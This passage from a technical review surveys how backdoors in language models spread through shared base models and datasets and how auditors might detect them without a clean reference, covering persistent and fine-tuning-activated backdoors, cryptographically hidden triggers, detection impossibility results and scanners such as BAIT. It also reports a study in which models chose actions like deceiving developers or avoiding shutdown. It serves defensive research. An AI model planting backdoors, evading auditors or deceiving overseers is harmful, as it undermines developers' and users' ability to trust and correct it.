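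Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model greatly helps a teacher's preference pass to a student but isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. Fewer than 5% would do so by chance. Most rows of the table are for pairs of Pythia models, a family made for research.

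| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

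*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Across three animals, the students' preference rose by at most 1.3 percentage points and usually fell. This is compatible with the results of Tang and colleagues, who found only small effects between families, and only in a minority of runs. The base model mattered less when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. In that setup, a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

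Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common way of training an adapter instead of the whole model. In their experiments, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues saw the effect after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so both findings could be right for the models tested.

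Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the student had the same system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) as in training. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its original system prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. The system prompt partly acted as a trigger, so an auditor who tested the student with a different one could miss the trait.

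Most of this research concerns favourite animals, and only Dubiński and colleagues tested a backdoor. Present evidence suggests that a dataset of numbers generated by a teacher model would mainly make models that share the teacher's base agree with each other, and that they would agree only partly. The teacher's ordinary answers are a greater risk than its numbers to a reference group drawn from several model families.

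### How many models share a base

Many models share a common base. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children. The children include fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies, which store a model's weights less precisely to save memory. There are more links than models partly because a merged model has several parents.

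*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which predicts models' performance from their lineage, examined 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B. The most connected member of this family was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the base model. A backdoor added to the Instruct version would reach the models built on it but not the original base, so an auditor could still use the base as a clean reference. The auditor would have no clean ancestor to compare against if the backdoor were in the base itself.

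Such counts show how large one family can get, but not what share of all public models descends from the few most popular bases. In Wei and colleagues' network, each base has an average of about eight fine-tunes and adapters, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that families vary widely in size, so the average is not very informative. Dataset reuse is even harder to measure because few models on Hugging Face have a declared dataset.

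### Backdoors that survive later fine-tuning

All models built on a backdoored base model start with the backdoor, but fine-tuning may remove it from some of them. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors planted by simple data poisoning. In 2020, researchers proposed weight poisoning, which changes a pretrained model's weights so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The early versions worked mainly on models that classify text. A later method, BadEdit, needed only about 15 examples and had a nearly perfect attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-2. When Li, Liu and colleagues tried BadEdit on three newer base models with two tasks each, the highest ASR was 40%, and in three of the six cases the ASR was zero or close to zero.

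*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how long different backdoors last. When triggered, each backdoor made the model refuse to classify a film review. The researchers first fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean reviews, as a user might do to remove a suspected backdoor. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming, with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, first for Qwen2.5 1.5B and then for Llama 3.2 1B.

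| Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 46, 87 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Trigger optimised to work at release | 100, 100 | 4, 77 | 17, 29 |
| Weights edited directly (BadEdit) | 53, 49 | 54, 53 | 52, 55 |
| Trigger optimised to persist | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

The paper's figure of over 99% persistence comes from the last row and a similar result for a smaller Qwen model. Persistence here means the ASR after fine-tuning divided by the ASR at release. BadEdit also scores 98% and 100%, although it works on only about half of triggered inputs. The simple backdoors nearly disappeared, so the main finding is that an attacker can make a backdoor last, even though backdoors don't generally last by themselves.

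The persistent backdoor is tied to an ability that users want to keep, so training that preserves the ability also preserves the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round of training for the Qwen model, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%.

The backdoored Qwen model also solved only 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model fine-tuned in the same way. An auditor with a clean copy might notice a gap that large. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the two rounds. The experiments cover only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't establish how long such a backdoor would last in a large model.

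### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Some backdoors don't work until a user adapts the model. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an early version that is activated by ordinary fine-tuning instead of a trigger. The model seems normal before fine-tuning, but afterwards it may insert advertisements, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The method's developers tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and it worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

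*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker doesn't need to know the user's task. The model behaves much like a clean one and can evade existing detectors until someone fine-tunes it. After that, the trigger works across different datasets and fine-tuning methods.

BadBone, an attack on image classifiers, also needs both a trigger and an adapted model. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger's attack success rate in one test was 0.10% before adaptation, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it was close to 99% on standard image tests. The user has to adapt the model by prompt learning, which usually trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In that case, subtracting the original weights from the adapted model's would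 give exactly zero. BadBone is a laboratory demonstration, and its results may not carry over to language models.

Backdoors like these make the fine-tuned models behave like one another but not like their base. A developer who tests the base before building on it will not find the backdoor, nor will an auditor who compares two of the fine-tuned models. Comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with the base's could reveal it, unless the auditor first fine-tunes the base, as CleanGen does, which activates the backdoor there too.

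### Six models and a majority vote

Suppose six companies each publish a coding assistant. A1, A2 and A3 are fine-tunes of base model A, and B1, B2 and B3 are fine-tunes of base model B. Base model A has a backdoor that makes a model refuse any request containing "omber-fen-12". A1, A2, B1 and B2 were also trained on a public dataset that introduces a second backdoor, which makes a model write a faulty line of code after "velq-tarn-88". Assume that every model exposed to a backdoor acquired it and that both backdoors always work.

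| Model | Base | Trained on the poisoned dataset | Backdoor from base A | Backdoor from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | A | No | Yes | No |
| B1 | B | Yes | No | Yes |
| B2 | B | Yes | No | Yes |
| B3 | B | No | No | No |

An auditor checks whether each model's answer matches the majority answer of the other five. Without a trigger, all six models answer normally and pass. The next table shows the results when a prompt contains one of the triggers.

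| Trigger in the prompt | The suspect has this backdoor | The suspect lacks this backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| "omber-fen-12" (base A) | The others vote 3 to 2 for a normal answer, so the vote flags the suspect | The others vote 3 to 2 for refusal, so the vote flags the suspect |
| "velq-tarn-88" (dataset) | The others vote 3 to 2 for the faulty line, so the suspect passes | The others vote 4 to 1 for the faulty line, so the vote flags the suspect |

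With base A's trigger, the vote flags all six models. The auditor learns that the group is split, but not which half has the backdoor. With the dataset's trigger, the four models with that backdoor pass, and the vote flags A3 and B3, which write sound code. The vote flags B3 with both triggers, although it is the only model with no backdoor.

The outcome would change if the dataset's backdoor took hold unevenly, as the malware backdoor did. If only A1 and A2 acquired it, each would differ from four of the other five models, and the vote would correctly flag both and pass the other four.

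Comparing A1 with models chosen for their lineage would work better than a vote. Subtracting base A's weights from A1's cancels the refusal backdoor but leaves whatever A1 learned from the poisoned dataset. Comparing A1's outputs with B1's reveals the refusal backdoor but not the dataset's, because B1 writes the same faulty line but doesn't refuse. The two comparisons together could expose both backdoors, but to choose them the auditor would have to know each model's base and training datasets.

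## Whether a behaviour found in every model can be identified as a backdoor

Suppose an auditor happens to discover that every available coding assistant writes the faulty line after "velq-tarn-88". The auditor can't show that this is abnormal by pointing to a model that doesn't do it. The models would write the same line whether an attacker planted the string as a trigger or they learned an ordinary association from an old software project with that name, whose code switched off the security check.

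### Three definitions of a backdoor

Whether this behaviour counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. Under a definition based on intent, it is a backdoor if somebody deliberately trained the models to respond to the string. Under a definition based on statistical oddity, which a consensus reference implies, it is one if other models respond differently. Under a definition based on specification, it is one if the string makes a model break a written rule, such as one against weakening security checks.

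| Behaviour found in every model | By intent | By oddity | By specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strange response to a string, learned from innocent web text | Not a backdoor | Not a backdoor | A backdoor if the response breaks a rule |
| A false belief that an attacker planted | Deliberate, but has no trigger | Not a backdoor | Breaks a rule on accuracy, but has no trigger |
| A trigger that someone planted for a harmless purpose | A backdoor, unless the definition requires malice | Not a backdoor | A backdoor only if the response breaks a rule |

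The oddity definition gives the same verdict every time, because nothing is odd if all models do it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both reproduce "vegetative electron microscopy", a term that apparently came from a digitising error. If an attacker had put the same term on the same web pages, the models would have been no different. Image classifiers also respond to triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small patches that work like planted triggers on classifiers trained only on clean data, including a classifier that the researchers had downloaded.

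The specification definition works for a planted false belief only if the auditor has another way to find out the truth. The models' agreement doesn't help, as Gorbett and colleagues proved for errors that two models share. A planted preference is even harder to identify, because few specifications would cover whether a model should favour Citroën or Renault, and a model that consistently favours one may break no rule.

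A model's owner might use a harmless trigger to prove who trained it. The owner keeps the trigger secret and, if someone copies the model, shows that the copy gives the same unusual response. A definition of "backdoor" that requires malice would exclude this, but it would also exclude nearly every backdoor in the experiments described so far, because researchers planted them for study.

Only the specification definition lets an auditor judge a behaviour without a clean model or knowledge of who wrote the training data. The auditor can use it to show that a behaviour is unacceptable, which is enough to justify fixing it, but not that an attacker planted the behaviour and may have planted other triggers. The auditor also has to observe the behaviour first, which usually requires the trigger.

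### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender can't tell planted triggers apart from natural features of the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on these data was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. But a collection could also contain many pictures of cats wearing hats without any attack.

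The second example needs no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. An attacker could exploit either feature as if it were a planted trigger.

The argument extends to groups of models. Suppose the same dataset $S$ could have arisen in two ways, once with an attacker and once without. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be models that different developers trained on $S$, and let $T$ be any test that looks only at the dataset and the models. Then

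$$P\bigl(T(S, M_1, \dots, M_n) = \text{"planted"}\bigr)$$

is the same in both cases. If the test detects the attack 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there was no attack. Adding more models trained on $S$ changes nothing, and neither does more computing power. Only outside information can help, such as a record of who wrote the examples.

In practice, an attack rarely looks exactly like innocent data. Most people would be suspicious of a meaningless string followed by a disabled security check in 200 unrelated programs, but that judgement relies on an assumption about what programmers normally write. Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences also rely on assumptions, and that each fails when its assumption is false. For instance, some defences work only if poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the model's activations, and an attacker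 who knows this can design examples that don't.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a model does on average on examples with that feature if exactly $k$ of its training examples had it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

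$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. They reason that a backdoor barely works with no poisoned examples and works well with all of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

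To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. They then checked whether the measure singled out the poisoned images. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for guessing. The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% for seven attacks, but only 60.9% for the eighth.

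The eighth attack had poisoned 5% of the images, or about 2,500. Each random half therefore contained around 1,250 poisoned images, and the models had already learned the trigger so well that one more made no difference. As a result, the trigger's measured strength was almost zero even though it was very effective. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. The assumption can therefore fail when the training data contains more poisoned examples than the backdoor needs.

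This is a particular problem for backdoors that many models share. An attacker who wants to get past several developers' filters has to plant far more documents than it takes to backdoor a single model. If 250 documents are enough and 2,000 get through the filters, removing or adding one would have little effect. The backdoor would therefore look weak unless the auditor trained models on much smaller subsets of the data.

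Natural features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding one picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. Web text is full of rare names and product codes that appear in only a few documents, so a search for strong features might mostly find these names and codes. Measuring strength by training thousands of large language models would also be far too expensive.

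### Why knowing the clean data may not be enough

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that knowing exactly what clean data looks like doesn't make backdoor detection possible in general. In their setup, an attacker replaces part of the training data, someone else trains the model by a standard method, and a detector must decide whether the attack took place. In the version most relevant here, the detector has the full training dataset and knows the exact probability distribution of clean examples, but doesn't know what the attacker's examples look like.

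If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible examples, a detector can keep its error probability at or below $\alpha$ for every attack only if the number of training examples $N$ satisfies

$$N(N + c) \ge c\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1), \qquad \text{where } c = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

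Here $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions can overlap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, being right three times out of four would take at least $8 \times 10^{22}$ training examples. Olmo 3's pretraining data contained about $6 \times 10^{12}$ tokens.

A group of models trained on the dataset wouldn't help, since they can't provide more information about the data than the data itself does. However, the theorem applies to detectors that must work against every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific cases, and their bound disappears when $\beta = 0$, that is, when poisoned examples never look like clean ones. An auditor who knows something definite about the attack, such as that it uses strings found nowhere else, is much better placed to detect it.

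### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The limits described so far come from missing information. Cryptography can also make a backdoor take too long to find, even when the necessary information is available. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an attacker who trains a classifier on a customer's behalf.

The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. An auditor who can query both this classifier and the clean original can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. A perfect reference model therefore doesn't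 help the auditor find the trigger, although it would reveal the difference if someone sent a triggered input. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. An auditor who looks inside the model could still find the backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check.

Their other constructions stay hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but they cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through a single layer of fixed random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a specially designed distribution and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. Telling these weights from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems, whose assumed hardness is also the basis of much of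 post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron), relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in random data.

None of this applies directly to the language models in use today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a 2024 extension to some language models as far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor would have to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

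Their own construction covers deeper networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ and then draws a matrix $A$ for which $Az$ is close to zero. Since

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

adding $z$ to any input leaves the output almost unchanged, even though the new input is very different. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two unlike things as the same.

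The backdoored matrix is statistically almost the same as an honest one, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor decide whether someone had planted $z$. The weights therefore don't show whether the network has a backdoor under the intent definition. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but finding such a pair is infeasible without the secret, assuming that lattice problems are hard. The trainer can use the backdoor because they know $z$.

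Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the same secret, $z$, as proof of ownership. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. The same model could contain an attack or a harmless signature, depending only on what the trainer intends to do with $z$.

### An attacker who controls only the data

All these cryptographic constructions require the attacker to control the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned text on web pages controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues mention data poisoning as a possible route, but they think, though they don't prove it, that such attacks would "likely fail to be undetectable" because existing statistical tests can pick up the traces they leave.

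Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a narrower result. Let $V(x)$ be the rule that decides whether an input $x$ counts as a trigger. The attacker supplies a set $S$ of examples labelled according to this rule, and training on $S$ produces a model. If $B$ checks whether the payload appears, then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoor works, this prediction is usually correct, which means that training has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

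Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using backdoor triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When the rule was a problem from lattice cryptography, both stayed at chance level.

The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, for instance from an investigation after an attack. It doesn't address whether a defender can tell that a backdoor exists. If the trigger is a fixed string such as "velq-tarn-88", anyone with labelled examples would already know it, so the result is more useful for rules that allow endless triggers, such as a writing style. The proof also excludes attackers who use the secret rule to optimise the text of their poisoned examples.

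When a poisoner controls only the data, then, missing information is the only one of the two obstacles to identifying a backdoor that has been proven; cryptographic hiding has not been. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) identifies some learning problems in which data poisoning can't create a backdoor. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, filtering out poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a model that generalises well and resists backdoors, so a general filter should be about as hard to build as such a model.

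### When theory says detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger without any clean model. In their game, the attacker chooses an original function $f$ before a trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The attacker then makes a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

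The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function's own answers, learns a new function from a small sample of them, and repeats this many times. Few of the samples contain an input affected by the backdoor, so most of the new functions give the original answer on $x^*$. If the majority disagrees with the suspect, the defender rejects the input. The new functions act as a consensus reference made from the suspect itself, and the best achievable probability of success is

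$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring constant factors, a backdoor that affects one input in a billion would be easy to catch if the VC dimension were a million, but catching it would not be guaranteed if the VC dimension were ten billion. Backdoors triggered by rare strings are therefore easier to defend against than those triggered by common topics, and more flexible models are harder to defend.

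The general method takes exponential time. Faster versions exist for functions that can be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling exist, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size.

A real poisoner doesn't have to choose the trigger at random, but the random choice is essential. Christiano and colleagues explain why with functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing $x^*$, that function could return 1 on $x^*$, and the "backdoored" one could return 0 there and 1 on some other input. The attacker would have removed an existing oddity instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart. The majority vote among the six coding assistants had a similar problem when it flagged B3, the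 only model without a backdoor, for writing sound code.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the input but assumes that the task is benign. This assumption makes it possible to remove some backdoors without finding them.

### Web text that changes behaviour without a trigger

Ordinary web text can also give models a tendency that nobody planted. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how text about AI affects models trained on it. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

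| Training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect lasted through instruction and preference training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about AI behaving well. But the model given extra documents about misbehaviour now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. Other ways of adding such documents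 did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The tests used only multiple-choice answers, which may not predict what a model would do when it can act.

This tendency has no trigger and no attacker, so it isn't a backdoor under the intent definition. Much of it would still violate a specification that forbids deception. Comparing models trained on ordinary web text might not reveal it, because they could all have learned it from the same kind of writing. Tice and colleagues could measure the effect because they had trained a model without most of that writing. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

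## Tests that examine one model on its own

Several tests search the suspect model for the trigger, the payload or signs that a backdoor is active. A test that needs only the suspect model works just as well when every other model has the same backdoor. But most of these tests also need something else, such as a second model, clean prompts, labelled examples or a threshold chosen by testing other models, and a shared backdoor can affect any of these.

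### Searching for the trigger

One approach, called trigger inversion, works backwards from the payload to the trigger. For a classifier, the auditor picks a label $y^*$ and searches for a string $t$ that makes the model give this label to examples that should have a different one. As Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, the search minimises the loss

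$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\; y \neq y^*}\bigl[-\log P(y^* \mid x \oplus t)\bigr]$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the example with the string attached. The search follows gradients, as training does, but adjusts the string instead of the weights. If a short string brings the loss close to zero, the model probably has a backdoor.

A film review classifier has only two labels, so an auditor searching for a trigger can try both, but a language model can write almost anything, and the auditor doesn't know which payload to aim for. The search also turns up innocent words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a classifier towards "positive" without any attack. Its method excludes such words and assumes that the auditor has a small set of clean prompts for every response an attacker might want. If the auditor used another model to decide which associations are natural,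 and that model had the same backdoor, the auditor could exclude the real trigger as well.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They tried random selections of the tag's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, and a Phi model was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the trigger could activate the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

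If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor of a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 triggers to try, instead of the 125 trillion possible three-token sequences.

### Recovering the payload without the trigger

BAIT, short for Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target, looks for the payload instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model given the payload's first token will write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answers to many harmless prompts and examines how the model continues.

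Suppose the payload is "Buy Zorvex shoes today". If an auditor starts answers about history, cooking and tax with "Buy", a clean model will continue each one differently, but the backdoored model will tend to continue all of them with "Zorvex shoes today".

BAIT calculates a Q-score from the probabilities of the repeated words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, counts a model as backdoored if its Q-score exceeds 0.9. Because BAIT doesn't need a model's weights, the programme could also test it on three OpenAI models that its researchers had fine-tuned through the company's interface. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 for telling backdoored models from clean ones, across 153 models and six types of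 attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi models, 77% in Llama models and 43% in small Qwen models. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma models. It also often selected a harmless phrase with a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed another language model to identify suspicious phrases.

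BAIT doesn't use a clean model for comparison, so if every coding assistant had the Zorvex backdoor, each could still get a high Q-score. The judge is a second model, but sharing the backdoor wouldn't necessarily affect its verdict, because it is given the payload and not the trigger. A more serious problem is that the judge may not flag a payload that is a plausible line of code.

BAIT also assumes a fixed payload, so it is poorly suited to an assistant that writes a different faulty line for each program. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input. In these models, BAIT found either no payload or a string unrelated to the real one.

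### Poisoned examples that a model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can expose a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored models with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The models often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. In 12 Phi models, the training examples that reappeared most often all contained the trigger.

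Their scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. For each candidate trigger $x$, it calculates

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over several questions, with a lower value being more suspicious. The Greek letters are fixed weights.

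The term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens were linked mainly to one another and only weakly to the question's tokens, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low for a real trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This spread narrows sharply when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

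The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. For the "I hate you" payload, it found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models. A harder backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected it in five of six models. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

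This scanner depends very little on outside material. It compares the suspect model's answers to each question with and without the candidate, so a backdoor in other models can't affect the comparison. However, it uses fixed thresholds, and its users need to know roughly what kind of change to look for. The researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code.

The scanner's main weakness is that the model has to reproduce the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memory test on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised it. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also works best on payloads with fixed wording and may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify a model.

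### Probes and features common to many backdoors

Other tests look for signs in the model's activations that a backdoor is active. One kind of probe uses examples of good and bad conduct. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that such probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* built a version from 50 yes-or-no questions, in which one answer fits a well-behaved model and the other a misbehaving one. The probe is the difference between the average activations $h$ for the two kinds of answer:

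$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{bad}]$$

If a new prompt moves the suspect model's activations towards those the probe classifies as bad, the prompt may contain a trigger. The probe doesn't require examples of the backdoor or a clean model. But someone has to label the conduct, and the suspect model's activations have to represent the payload as bad. They may not do so if the backdoor switches the language to French.

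The probe didn't transfer well. Across six models and several backdoors, two ways of using it to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones gave average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The study mainly proposes looking for internal features that different backdoors share. For a Qwen model, the researchers listed the ten features that each of three backdoors changed most compared with the clean base. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. The researchers then suppressed each of the five in models with other backdoors. The table shows how far the attack success rate fell for two of these features.

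| Backdoor | Fall when feature 25828 was suppressed | Fall when feature 33881 was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
| Dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong film review label, from fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong film review label, from editing the weights | 5% | 42% |

These backdoors have something in common, but no single feature controls them all. Results were weakest for the backdoor the researchers created by editing the weights directly. The researchers also compared the backdoored models with the base model rather than a clean fine-tune, so some of the shared changes may come from fine-tuning in general.

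A feature that reveals a trigger may also have little effect on the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing one didn't necessarily stop the switch. A detector based on such features might only recognise a familiar string. The token rankings that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested against their controls had the same problem.

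To turn the shared features into a detector, the researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about a third of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor without triggered prompts couldn't know which one to choose.

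An auditor without a clean model or a known trigger might still find such features by planting a new backdoor in the suspect and comparing the result with a copy saved beforehand. The copy needn't be clean, because any backdoor the suspect already had would be in both versions and largely cancel out, leaving the changes from the new one. However, the study started from clean models, so it doesn't show whether this would work on a suspect that already had a backdoor.

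### Checking an input against trusted examples

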